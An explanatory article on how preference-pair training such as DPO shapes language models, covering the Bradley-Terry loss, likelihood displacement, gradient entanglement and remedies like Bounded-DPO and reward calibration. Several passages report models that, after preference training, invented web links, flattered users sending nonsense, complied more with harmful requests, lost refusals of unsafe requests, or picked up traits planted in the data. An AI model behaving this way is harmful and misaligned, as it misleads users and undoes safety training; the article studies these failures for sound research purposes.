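# How errors in the rejected answer of a preference pair distort what a language model learns

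## How a preference pair teaches a model

Preference training is a stage of language model training in which the model learns from comparisons between answers. A developer collects prompts, obtains two answers to each, and has a person or a program pick the better one. The prompt and its two answers form a preference pair. The answer picked is called the chosen answer and the other is called the rejected answer, even if the labeller picked the worse one. Preference training usually comes after pretraining, where the model learns to predict large amounts of text, and after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where it learns to imitate example answers without comparing them with alternatives.

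Comparisons are attractive because people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out. For a poem or an essay, there may also be no single right answer to imitate. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a small model from the Chinese video company Bilibili, found that preference pairs helped most on tasks where quality is easy to recognise but hard to define.

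The drawback of a preference pair is that it teaches less directly than an SFT example, because the model learns from the differences between two answers rather than from the content of one. Depending on the chosen answer, a mistake in the rejected answer may teach the model to avoid that mistake, teach it something unrelated, or teach it nothing.

### Where the pairs and labels come from

In the basic recipe that Rafailov and colleagues describe, the developer samples both answers from the SFT model and human labellers pick the better one. Most popular public datasets now use a strong language model to judge the answers of other models instead, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A developer can also skip the judging. For *Olmo 3* (2025), an open language model from the research institute Ai2, the developers took the chosen answer to each of 200,000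 prompts from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected answer from one in the same family with 0.6 billion, assuming that the larger model answers better overall. They filtered the chosen answers but not the rejected ones, since a wrong rejected answer might make a useful contrast.

Answers that come from the model in training are on-policy, and answers from anywhere else (another model, a person, an old dataset) are off-policy. Practitioners disagree about how much this matters. Lambert recounts that the developers of Tülu 3, a 2024 model, wanted at least some on-policy answers so that training would act on text the model produces, whereas the Olmo 3 team put more weight on the size and kind of the difference between the two answers. Li and colleagues found that the source mattered a good deal when the chosen answers were refusals of unsafe requests. They compared refusals written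 by people with refusals that the SFT model produced under a suitable instruction. The SFT model assigned very low probability to the human refusals, and training toward them made the model refuse too much and forget other skills. Training toward the model's own refusals had neither side effect.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and receives a numerical reward, has become the central part of the training recipe since 2025, according to Lambert and Timbers (2026) in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*. Preference pairs are still used, however. *Ministral 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of small open models from the French company Mistral, describes a preference stage for both the instruction-following and the reasoning models. For each prompt, the training software samples two answers from the current model, and a second model estimates how likely each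 is to be the better one. Those probabilities replace the usual hard label. An answer that gets stuck in an endless loop automatically counts as the worse one. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) reports a run on 195,123 preference examples, and Li and colleagues built more than 100,000 pairs.

### Training a reward model

One use of the pairs is to train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt x and an answer y and returns a score R(x, y). Nobody supplies the right scores. The developer has only the labels, so there has to be some assumption that connects scores to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which statisticians long used to rank competitors from their wins and losses. It sets the probability that answer y₁ beats answer y₂ to

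P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp R(x, y₁) / [exp R(x, y₁) + exp R(x, y₂)] = σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88.

Write y⁺ for the chosen answer and y⁻ for the rejected one. The reward-model loss for a single pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the label:

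L = −log σ(R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻)).

Training lowers the average of this loss over all pairs. The difference inside the brackets is the margin. At a margin of 0 the loss is 0.69, and at a margin of 2 it is 0.13.

The loss depends only on the margin between the chosen and rejected answers' scores, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change it. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review of the statistics, states this property for the model in general. When a reward model is trained this way, two terrible answers produce the same loss as two excellent ones if the gap between their scores is the same, so the pair contains no information about whether the chosen answer is any good.

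After training the reward model, the developer uses it to train the policy, which is the language model viewed as a probability distribution π(y | x) over answers y to a prompt x. Reinforcement learning raises the policy's average score minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model π_ref, a frozen copy of the policy from before preference training. A constant β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the policy could start producing strange answers for which the reward model's scores are unreliable.

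### Training the policy directly

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, gets rid of the separate reward model. The derivation is short. For any reward R, the policy that maximises reward minus penalty has a known form:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The best policy, in other words, takes the reference model's probabilities and tilts them toward high-reward answers. Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless in practice. But one can take logarithms and solve for the reward:

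R(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

The term with Z(x) depends on the prompt alone. It is the same for both answers in a pair, and the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference of their rewards, so the term cancels. What remains is a score that anyone can compute from the policy and its frozen copy:

s(x, y) = β log [π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)].

An answer's score is thus β times the change in its log-probability since preference training began. Substituting s for R in the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss for one pair:

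L_DPO = −log σ(s(x, y⁺) − s(x, y⁻)).

To see what a training step does, write m for the margin s(x, y⁺) − s(x, y⁻). The derivative of −log σ(m) with respect to m is −σ(−m). The reference model is frozen, so it contributes nothing when one differentiates m with respect to the policy's parameters, and the chain rule gives the direction of the step:

−∇L_DPO = β · σ(−m) · [∇log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇log π(y⁻ | x)].

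The first term in the square brackets raises the probability of the chosen answer, as SFT would, and the second lowers the probability of the rejected answer. Both terms are multiplied by the weight σ(−m), which shrinks as the margin grows. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so every score is 0 and the weight is 0.5. The weight falls to 0.12 at a margin of 2 and to 0.02 at a margin of 4. If the policy ranks a pair the wrong way round, with a margin of −2, the weight is 0.88. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model's text degenerate.

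These margins correspond to large shifts in probability. Li and colleagues trained with β = 0.1, and at that setting a margin of 2 means that the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one have grown by a factor of e^20, or about 485 million. The factor is so large because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens, the words and word fragments that the model produces one at a time. If the shift is spread evenly over two answers of 200 tokens each, each token's probability changes by about 5%.

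The raising and lowering terms have equal weight in the formula, but they need not have equal effects. The loss does not fix the probability of either answer, so both can fall while the margin between them grows, which is known as likelihood displacement. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the two terms separately by computing, at earlier checkpoints, whether each pushed the model toward or away from the answers it gave at the end of DPO training. On new prompts from the training dataset, the raising term accounted for nearly all of the movement toward the final answers. On prompts from a different dataset, the raising term led at first, but the roles swapped late in training, and the lowering term then moved the model toward its final answers. The swap appeared in two small models, so it may not hold more widely.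 If it does, flaws in the rejected answers would do much of their damage on prompts unlike the training data, where a developer is less likely to look.

### The label gives no reason

A labeller may reject an answer because of one wrong number in the fourth line, but the label records only which answer the labeller preferred. The loss compares the two whole answers, and gradient descent adjusts whatever parameters widen the margin between them. Training therefore reinforces every feature found only in the chosen answer and penalizes every feature found only in the rejected one. The effects on features that both answers share cancel out. In DPO, this cancellation is exact for a shared opening. If both answers begin with the same sentence, its tokens have the same probabilities and gradients in both, so they drop out of the difference.

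Learning from preference pairs is closely related to contrastive learning, which trains by pulling matched examples together and pushing others apart. *Olmo 3* describes preference tuning as a stage of contrastive learning.

A reward model with three features can show how a preference pair changes the weights. Suppose each answer to a maths problem has or lacks a sound method, an arithmetic slip and a bulleted layout, and its reward is the sum of the weights of the features it has. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) traces this linear form to work by Springall in 1973. All weights start at zero and the step size is 1. Each step adds σ(−m) times the feature difference to the weights. The margin m starts at zero, so the first multiplier is 0.5.

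| | Sound method | Arithmetic slip | Bulleted layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rejected answer | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Difference | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| First update | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

The bulleted layout gets as much credit as the absence of the arithmetic slip. The sound method, arguably the most valuable part of either answer, gets none because both answers have it. The new reward model therefore gives the same score, 0, to two new answers that both use a sound method, even though one is plain with correct arithmetic and the other is bulleted with a slip.

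Training on the same pair again doesn't break the tie between the two fresh answers, even after a thousand steps. The margin is now 1, so the next multiplier is σ(−1) = 0.27, and the weights move to −0.77 and +0.77.

If the chosen answer also contains the slip, and the weights start again from zero, the features are (1, 1, 1) against (1, 1, 0). The difference is (0, 0, +1), so the update changes only the weight on layout. The bulleted answer with the slip now scores 0.5, and the plain correct answer scores 0. The labeller made no mistake, since the two answers were equally wrong and the chosen one was easier to read, but the pair has still produced a reward model that ranks a wrong answer above a right one.

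Adding a pair whose chosen answer is plain and correct and whose rejected answer is bulleted and has the slip would fix this. Its difference is (0, −1, −1). Starting from zero weights, averaging it with the pair in the table gives an update of 0.5 × (0, −1, 0), so the weight on layout doesn't change. An incidental difference, meaning one that isn't the reason an answer is better, therefore does harm only when it falls more often on one side across the dataset. Collecting more pairs with the same imbalance only strengthens its effect on the reward model.

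*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparison labels alone can't identify the true rewards, however many labels a developer collects and whatever network the developer fits to them. In the paper's model, a labeller's choice depends on the true reward of each answer, the attention the labeller pays to the difference in reward, and a default leaning toward one answer that has nothing to do with reward. For any rewards and levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the observed choices exactly. This result is a worst case because it puts no limits on the defaults. A developer can do better by learning about the labellers' habits from a source other than the labels.

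### From three features to a real model

A language model has no list of three features, but similar arithmetic applies. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that as long as training keeps the policy near the reference model, the DPO score s(x, y) is approximately linear in the change to the parameters. The gradient of the answer's log-probability replaces the feature list. Two answers share a "feature" in this sense when the same change to the parameters makes both more likely.

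That overlap lets a pair affect answers it doesn't contain. Gopalan and colleagues build a case with three possible answers, whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with a single adjustable parameter. Raising the parameter makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely. If most of the pairs compare the first answer with the third, DPO raises the parameter to put the first ahead, and the second answer, which is the best of the three, becomes less likely. The labels follow the true rewards, so the damage comes from the mix of comparisons in the dataset and a policy too rigid to satisfy all of them. Real models are much less rigid, so I read this as a proof that the failure is possible, but how often it happens remains an open question.

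The same thing happens in real datasets. For *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) wrote new preference pairs for 5% of the prompts in Dolci, the public preference dataset behind Olmo 3. In each new pair, the chosen answer showed some trait, such as overconfidence or a habit of mentioning goblins, and the rejected answer was neutral. The trained model picked up each trait. In the goblin case, it mentioned goblins in about half of all responses, including ones on unrelated topics, according to *Predictive Data Debugging*, a summary of the work by the interpretability company Goodfire. The pairs weren't solely responsible, because the team had also added the traits to 5% of the SFT data. They did this because preference training can do little with a behaviour that the policy almost never shows.

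Models trained on Dolci learned behaviors that nobody had deliberately put in the data. Goodfire found that after DPO on the dataset's roughly 260,000 pairs, models gave many more web links in answers on sensitive topics, and almost all of the links were invented. The models also flattered users who sent nonsense about physics. In its own account of the findings, Ai2 (2026) adds that preference training made Olmo more willing to comply with harmful requests. It says Goodfire traced part of this to pairs whose chosen answer went along with such a request while the rejected answer discouraged it. Goodfire sells tools for this kind of audit and has an interest in finding problems, but Ai2 publishes the pairs and anyone can read them.

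### Kinds of defective pair

If a pair teaches the difference between its answers, one can sort defective pairs by what that difference contains:

- The two answers are near-copies. Almost everything cancels, and the update rests on a few tokens.
- The rejected solution is mostly right. DPO lowers the probability of the whole text, sound steps included, except where the chosen answer offsets the push.
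- Both answers contain the same error. The error cancels, and whatever else differs takes the credit.
- The final answer and the reasoning disagree. A label that depends on the final answer alone can reward a bad argument or punish a good one. Mistral, for instance, removed the reasoning text from its models' answers before scoring them.
- The two answers come from different models. Every habit that separates the models then lines up with the label.
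- Length, layout or tone goes along with the label across the dataset, and a reward model learns to score style where it should score correctness.
- The rejected answer is the better one. This is label noise, and it reverses the sign of the update; when Goodfire swapped the labels on suspect pairs from an earlier Ai2 model's data, a harmful behaviour fell by 78%.

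## When the rejected answer closely resembles the chosen one

Preference datasets contain many pairs whose two answers hardly differ. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from UltraFeedback, a popular dataset for which several language models answered each prompt and GPT-4 picked the better answer. In one pair, the chosen answer is "Dan, the protagonist, got a coke out of the cooler" and the rejected answer is almost the same sentence without "the protagonist". In another, both answers are the single word "Female."

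The identical pair has no effect, because its two gradients cancel. DPO on data like the pair about Dan often makes both answers less likely, rather than having the small effect one might expect, such as a slight lean toward naming the protagonist. Yang and colleagues saw the same drop in likelihood on held-out prompts.

Several groups reported in 2024 that DPO training can make the chosen answer less likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement and asked where the lost probability goes. Some other answer must become more likely, and nothing in the DPO loss controls which one.

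### "No", "Never" and "Yes"

Razin and colleagues began with about the smallest test possible. The prompt showed the model a statement and asked whether it would say it, and the model replied with one token. After light SFT on such replies, they ran DPO for 100 steps on one prompt and one pair, such as "No" chosen over "Never". They repeated this with ten prompts for each pair and dropped any run in which the loss rose at any step.

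The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability between any two steps, averaged over runs.

| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Gainers with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes, yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | none |

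When the two tokens were opposites, the probability moved to other spellings of the chosen word. When they were close in meaning, some of it moved to words that mean something else entirely.

The swing toward "Yes" was brief, though. In OLMo-1B, "Yes" had gained 0.40 by step 5, but by step 25 most of the probability was on " no", and it stayed on " no" and " No" until the end. Both are the right answer, but they are separate tokens from "No" because of the leading space and, in " no", the lowercase letter. The starting point also mattered. Without the round of SFT, "No" fell only from 0.98 to 0.85 in OLMo-1B, and the words that gained the most probability did not include any with the opposite meaning.

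Still, the experiment rules out some explanations. Earlier papers had attributed displacement to models being too small, conflicts between training examples, or long answers. Here, displacement happened in an 8-billion-parameter model that had only one prompt and one token to learn.

### Training on two refusals

Besides using DPO to teach one-word replies, Razin and colleagues tested it on more realistic safety training, where the only aim was to make the model refuse unsafe requests more often. They took the requests from the benchmark SORRY-Bench and sampled two answers to each from the model being trained. They then used a judge model to label each answer as a refusal or not, and preferred refusals to non-refusals.

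Both models already refused most of the requests, so for more than 70% of the prompts, both samples were refusals, and a reward model picked the better one. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. It dropped by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

Picking the winner at random gave similar results to using the reward model, so the drop in refusals does not seem to come from the reward model favouring weak refusals. Training only on pairs of two refusals lowered the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs of two harmful answers. The drop disappeared when the researchers paired a refusal with a harmful answer, using answers that other models had written and people had labelled. Those pairs were off-policy, while the pairs that lowered the refusal rate were on-policy, so sampling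 answers from the model being trained does not protect against this problem.

Because both answers refuse, refusing gets no credit in the three-feature reward model described earlier. This explains why DPO failed to make the models refuse more, but we need to look more closely at the gradients to explain why they refused less.

### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out a simple condition. Write g⁺ for the gradient of log π(y⁺ | x) and g⁻ for the gradient of log π(y⁻ | x). One DPO step moves the parameters by C(g⁺ − g⁻), where C is the learning rate times βσ(−m). For small steps, the two log-probabilities then change by

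Δ log π(y⁺ | x) ≈ C(‖g⁺‖² − ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩),

Δ log π(y⁻ | x) ≈ C(⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ − ‖g⁻‖²).

The inner product ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ is large when the same parameter changes make both answers more likely. Yuan and colleagues call this coupling gradient entanglement. It leaves three possible outcomes:

- If the inner product is smaller than both ‖g⁺‖² and ‖g⁻‖², the chosen answer becomes more likely and the rejected answer less likely.
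- If it is larger than ‖g⁺‖² but smaller than ‖g⁻‖², both answers become less likely.
- If it is larger than ‖g⁻‖² but smaller than ‖g⁺‖², both become more likely, which is bad news when the rejected answer is dangerous.

The margin grows in every case, so the training loss looks healthy throughout.

For example, let g⁺ = (1, 0) and g⁻ = (2, 1). The inner product is 2, and the squared lengths are 1 and 5. The chosen answer's log-probability changes by C(1 − 2) = −C and the rejected answer's by C(2 − 5) = −3C. The margin widens by 2C (before the factor β), but the policy becomes less likely to give the answer the labeller preferred.

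A close resemblance between the two answers lowers the chosen answer's probability only if the rejected answer's gradient, g⁻, is also longer than the chosen answer's gradient, g⁺. If the gradients are equally long, their inner product can't exceed the squared length of g⁺, so the chosen answer's probability can't fall. Yuan and colleagues found that g⁻ is often longer.

The effect of a shared opening on training cancels out, but shared text after the first difference doesn't cancel, because the model predicts it from a different context in each answer. In a simplified model of answers that differ in one token, training makes the chosen version of that token more likely and every later token of the chosen answer less likely. The proof assumes that the shared ending is more likely after the chosen token than after the rejected one.

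To test this, the team trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of short messages. When the two answers were "Positive." and "Negative.", the chosen answer became more likely. When they were "Positive sentiment" and "Negative sentiment", it became less likely, and lengthening the shared ending by adding "based on my judgement" to both made it even less likely. This suggests that pairs that differ only by a small correction early in a long answer are risky, although edited near-copies can also help, as the next section shows.

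### Why the probability can move to an opposite meaning

Razin and colleagues traced the lost probability to the last layer of the network. A language model condenses the text so far into a hidden vector h. Each token z in the vocabulary has a vector W_z, and the inner product ⟨W_z, h⟩, called a logit, determines how likely that token is to come next. To simplify the mathematics, Razin and colleagues treat h as if training could adjust it directly.

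For a pair of one-token answers, a DPO step moves h in the direction W(y⁺) − W(y⁻). Any third token z then gains or loses log-probability according to

⟨W_z, W(y⁺) − W(y⁻)⟩,

plus a term that is the same for all third tokens. The gainers are thus the tokens that point along the difference between the two answers, and these need not resemble the chosen answer. "No" and "Never" presumably share a large component that stands for negation. Subtracting one vector from the other removes it, and what is left has little to do with saying no.

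In an invented example, each token has two coordinates, one for negation and one for how well the word fits as a plain reply, and h = (0.31, 0.90). The table shows how one step changes the log-probabilities, in units of C.

| Token | Vector | Starting probability | Effect of moving h | Effect of moving the token vectors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (4, 2) | 0.6 | −0.80 | +0.45 | −0.35 |
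| Never | (4, 0) | 0.1 | −4.80 | −1.35 | −6.15 |
| Yes | (−4, 4) | 0.3 | +3.20 | −0.45 | +2.75 |

The difference between "No" and "Never" is (0, 2), so h moves toward plain replies. "Yes" is the plainest of the three, and its logit rises twice as much as that of "No". Because probabilities must add up to 1, "No" becomes less likely than before, even though its logit also rises.

In real models, Razin and colleagues split W(y⁺) − W(y⁻) into a part along the chosen token's vector and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part was the longer of the two for the models and pairs in their one-token experiment, so unrelated or opposite words could gain a lot of probability.

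The push in the token vectors column always favours the chosen token. If training can't change h, this push is the only one, so the chosen token can't become less likely. This resolves an apparent conflict between the two papers, since Yuan and colleagues prove that the chosen answer becomes more likely in the one-token case only for a model with frozen hidden vectors. It is also why Razin and colleagues consider the squeezing effect, covered in a later section, an incomplete explanation of displacement.

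### Measuring resemblance inside the model

For longer answers, the theorem adds inner products between the hidden vectors of the two answers. Razin and colleagues turned these into a score that anyone can compute before training, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES). Let H⁺ be the sum of the hidden vectors from which the model predicts each token of the chosen answer, and H⁻ the same sum for the rejected answer. Then

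CHES = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖².

A higher CHES score means the model represents the two answers more similarly. The formula has the same form as Yuan's condition, in which the chosen answer becomes less likely when ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ − ‖g⁺‖² is positive. CHES replaces the gradients g⁺ and g⁻ with hidden vectors, which take only one forward pass to obtain. It also sets all the coefficients in the theorem to 1, which is a rough approximation because, on average, only about 69% of them were positive in the models and datasets the team checked.

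The approximation worked well in testing. The team ranked UltraFeedback pairs by CHES, took groups of 512 pairs from five points along the ranking, and trained a fresh copy of the model on each group. The higher a group's score, the further the probability of its chosen answers fell, without exception, and in the lowest-scoring group it rose. Pal and colleagues had earlier suggested edit distance, the number of changes that turn one text into the other, as a warning sign. Ranking by edit distance did not usefully predict the drop, since the chosen answers became more likely in almost every group. Edit distance can be large even between two refusals that the model treats as nearly the same.

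CHES has a bias toward length. Nearly all the inner products between hidden vectors are positive, so a long rejected answer raises the score by adding more terms. The UltraFeedback test didn't correct for length, which may account for some of the score's success there. For the refusal experiment, the team divided out the lengths.

In that experiment, the researchers trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest corrected scores. The refusal rate no longer dropped, and it ended up higher than with an SFT term added to the loss. As one would hope, the selected pairs mostly consisted of one refusal and one harmful answer. But the training set had only about 370 prompts, so 5% is about 18 pairs. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but beyond that the refusal rate dropped again. This is good evidence that contrast between the two answers matters. It is weaker evidence that a developer could clean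 a large dataset this way, since few developers can do without 85% of their pairs.

### Why the rejected answer can dominate

Two papers argue that the DPO loss itself encourages the imbalance between the answers. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, point out that the loss depends on the policy only through the ratio π(y⁺ | x)/π(y⁻ | x). Driving the rejected answer's probability to zero therefore drives the loss to zero, whatever happens to the chosen answer. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, compare the derivatives of the loss with respect to the two probabilities. Their ratio is

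(∂L/∂π⁻) / (∂L/∂π⁺) = −π⁺/π⁻,

with π⁺ and π⁻ short for the two probabilities. If the chosen answer is 100 times as likely as the rejected one, the loss is 100 times as sensitive to the rejected answer's probability. As π⁻ approaches zero, the derivative for the rejected answer grows without limit (for β below 1) and the derivative for the chosen answer vanishes.

This argument depends partly on taking derivatives with respect to probabilities. The DPO gradient shows that the derivatives with respect to log-probabilities are equal and opposite, and training adjusts parameters, not probabilities. However, a similar imbalance does appear in the lengths of g⁺ and g⁻. For a choice between two tokens, the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the logits has length √2(1 − p), where p is the token's probability. This length is 0.14 when p is 0.9 and 1.40 when p is 0.01. So as training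 makes the rejected answer less likely, g⁻ tends to get longer, and Yuan's condition requires a longer g⁻ for the chosen answer's probability to fall.

Yan and colleagues observed this in a small network with four prompts and ten possible answers. The chosen answers became more likely at first and then less likely, as probability moved to two answers that appeared in no pair. Cho and colleagues found that both the chosen and rejected answers became less likely in a Qwen language model with 0.5 billion parameters. They trained it for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback, instead of the more usual single pass over the full dataset, so their result shows the long-term effect of the loss and overstates what happens in ordinary training. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that displacement occurs mainly in outlier tokens and attributes it to the loss not accounting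 for answers outside the training data.

### Changing the balance between the two answers

Most remedies change how strongly training pushes on each answer. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, show that a wide range of losses produce a step of the form

a·g⁺ − b·g⁻,

and differ only in the two positive numbers a and b. DPO sets them equal. If the two gradients have cosine similarity ρ > 0, the chosen answer doesn't fall and the rejected answer doesn't rise as long as a/b lies between

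ρ‖g⁻‖/‖g⁺‖ and (1/ρ)‖g⁻‖/‖g⁺‖.

For the gradients (1, 0) and (2, 1) in the example above, a/b has to lie between 2 and 2.5. DPO's ratio of 1 is too low, so both answers become less likely. The range narrows as ρ approaches 1, so a suitable ratio is hardest to find for the pairs that need it most.

The oldest remedy is to add an SFT term, −α log π(y⁺ | x), to the loss, which raises a by α and doesn't change b. Razin and colleagues found that this stopped the fall in refusals. Cho and colleagues object that α is hard to set. With the common values β = 0.1 and α = 1, a/b is 21 at the start and about 85 once the margin reaches 2, because DPO's contribution to both weights shrinks while the SFT term's contribution to a stays at α. In Cho and colleagues' long Qwen run, the policy moved far from the reference model and gave the chosen answers probabilities close to 1.

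DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a penalty only when the chosen answer becomes less likely than under the reference model. Cho and colleagues found that in a toy problem it kept the chosen answer's probability from falling but barely raised it. Reducing the rejected answer's probability to zero still minimises the DPO-Positive loss.

DPO-Shift multiplies the rejected answer's score by a number f slightly below 1. Yang and colleagues prove that, for small steps, this makes the chosen answer more likely than plain DPO does whenever the inner product ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ is positive. It was positive for 71.4% of the UltraFeedback test pairs they checked. However, the margin between the chosen and rejected answers is smaller on most pairs. When they raised f above 1, to 1.05, their Llama model soon produced unreadable text.

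Bounded-DPO, from Cho and colleagues, replaces π(y⁻ | x) in the loss with a mixture, λπ(y⁻ | x) + (1 − λ)π_ref(y⁻ | x). The mixture can't fall below (1 − λ)π_ref(y⁻ | x), which limits how much suppressing the rejected answer can reduce the loss. If training starts from the reference model on a single pair and the loss never rises, the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the mixture can't drop below its starting value. The chosen answer then keeps at least 1 − λ of its original probability, or half at the recommended λ = 0.5. This guarantee doesn't extend to training on a whole dataset.

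Chen and colleagues' method, reward calibration, estimates the lengths of the two gradients during training and sets a/b to ‖g⁻‖/‖g⁺‖, the middle of the safe range on a logarithmic scale. In the example, this ratio is 2.24. With it, the chosen answer's log-probability rises by about 0.24 and the rejected answer's falls by about 0.53, in units of the step size times b. Yuan and colleagues had suggested the same ratio in 2024.

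| Method | a/b, the push on the chosen answer relative to the rejected one |
|---|---|
| DPO | 1 |
| Filtering by CHES | 1, on fewer pairs |
| Added SFT term | 1 + α/(βσ(−m)), which keeps growing with the margin |
| DPO-Positive | above 1 while the chosen answer is below its starting probability, otherwise 1 |
| DPO-Shift | 1/f |
| Bounded-DPO | 1/λ at the start, rising as the rejected answer becomes less likely |
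| Reward calibration | ‖g⁻‖/‖g⁺‖, estimated during training |

### How well the remedies work

Cho and colleagues tested these methods on IFEval, which measures how well a model follows precise instructions. On the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, Bounded-DPO scored 27.15 in total, compared with 26.46 for DPO-Positive, 25.95 for DPO with an SFT term and 25.25 for DPO alone. On the 7-billion-parameter model, Bounded-DPO scored 74.28 and DPO 72.73, while DPO-Positive scored slightly lower than DPO. The researchers ran each configuration once, so a difference of a point may be noise.

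DPO-Shift has a mixed record. Yang and colleagues tried 16 settings of f on MT-Bench, where a strong model grades conversations. Seven beat DPO on Llama-3-8B and three did on Qwen2-7B. That is weak evidence for a method with an extra setting to tune, although DPO-Shift kept the chosen answers much more likely than DPO did, as intended.

On Mistral-7B, reward calibration raised DPO's average over six benchmarks from 24.26 to 36.44, but the DPO run without calibration had probably collapsed. It scored 22.70 on ARC, a multiple-choice science test on which guessing gets about 25, and most of the other losses averaged about 36 without calibration. On Qwen2.5-7B, where DPO trained normally, calibration raised the average by only 0.48. Calibration seems to help mainly when training would otherwise collapse, and it added only about 24 minutes to an 11-hour run.

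Researchers still disagree about whether to remove near-identical pairs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against removing them. Its method, MixDPO, trains on the difficult pairs within a curriculum, and it outperformed DPO-Positive and an added SFT term on Llama-3-8B with UltraFeedback. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also keeps such pairs, but treats them as hints about a hidden objective instead of directly widening their margins. DPO derives its loss from a penalty for drifting from the reference model, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces that penalty while leaving the data unchanged.

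These results don't really contradict Razin's. UltraFeedback pairs come from several models and differ in many small ways that may be worth learning, whereas a second refusal from the same model adds little to the first. The later work has confirmed that the probabilities of both answers often fall during DPO training in Qwen, Mistral and Llama models. It provides much less evidence about safety, because Cho, Yang and Chen measured instruction following, conversation, reasoning and general knowledge. The evidence that displacement can undo refusals still comes mainly from two small models from 2024.

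### When displacement does no harm

A fall in the chosen answer's probability can be harmless. Any particular 200-token answer is extremely unlikely to begin with, and the model is no worse if the lost probability moves to an equally good paraphrase. Razin and colleagues call such cases benign. They suspect that most displacement in general instruction training is benign, since DPO has improved many models there.

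The tests of DPO-Shift support this view. With f = 0.5, the chosen answers stayed far more likely than under DPO, but Llama-3-8B scored 6.12 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.51 under DPO. Protecting the chosen answer so strongly reduced what the model could learn from the contrast. The chosen answer may also be mediocre, preferred only because the other was worse, in which case there is no reason to keep it likely.

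When training lowers the probability of the chosen answer, the harm depends on how many other good answers are close to it. A request for travel advice has many acceptable replies, so the lost probability will probably go to one of them. A maths problem has few correct solutions, so almost any probability they lose goes to wrong answers. Several groups saw DPO lower maths and reasoning scores in 2024, and Razin and colleagues classify those results as harmful displacement.

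## When the rejected solution is mostly right

Displacement does its clearest damage on maths problems, where a wrong solution usually contains a lot of correct work. *InT* (2026), a paper on learning from a model's failed attempts, reports that more than 60% of first mistakes came after the 50th step. But the label "rejected" applies to the whole text, so in these cases DPO lowers the probability of fifty or more correct steps along with the mistake. Raising the probability of the chosen answer offsets part of this effect, by an amount that depends on where the two answers diverge.

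### Which sound steps DPO penalises

An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens,

log π(y | x) = Σ_t log π(y_t | x, y_<t),

where y_<t stands for everything before token t. Suppose the two answers first differ at token k. The terms for the shared opening cancel exactly, as explained earlier, so the DPO step depends only on

Σ_{t≥k} ∇log π(y⁺_t | x, y⁺_<t) − Σ_{t≥k} ∇log π(y⁻_t | x, y⁻_<t).

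For example, a customer buys four pens at 3 dollars each and a notebook at 5 dollars, and pays with a 20-dollar note. The chosen answer is "The pens cost 12. With the notebook that is 17. The change is 20 − 17 = 3." The rejected answer gets the addition wrong and ends with 2.

| Part of the rejected answer | Sound? | Counterpart in the chosen answer | Effect of DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pens cost 12. With the notebook that is | Yes | Same words, same context | None, exact cancellation |
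| 18 | No | 17, same context | Pushes it down |
| The change is 20 − | Yes | Same words, after a different total | Pushes it down, with a partial offset |
| 18 = 2 | Yes, given the line before | 17 = 3 | Pushes it down, with a partial offset |

DPO penalises the subtraction 20 − 18 = 2 in the rejected answer even though it is correct. Training on the chosen answer offsets this penalty only to the extent that the same parameters handle the subtractions in both answers.

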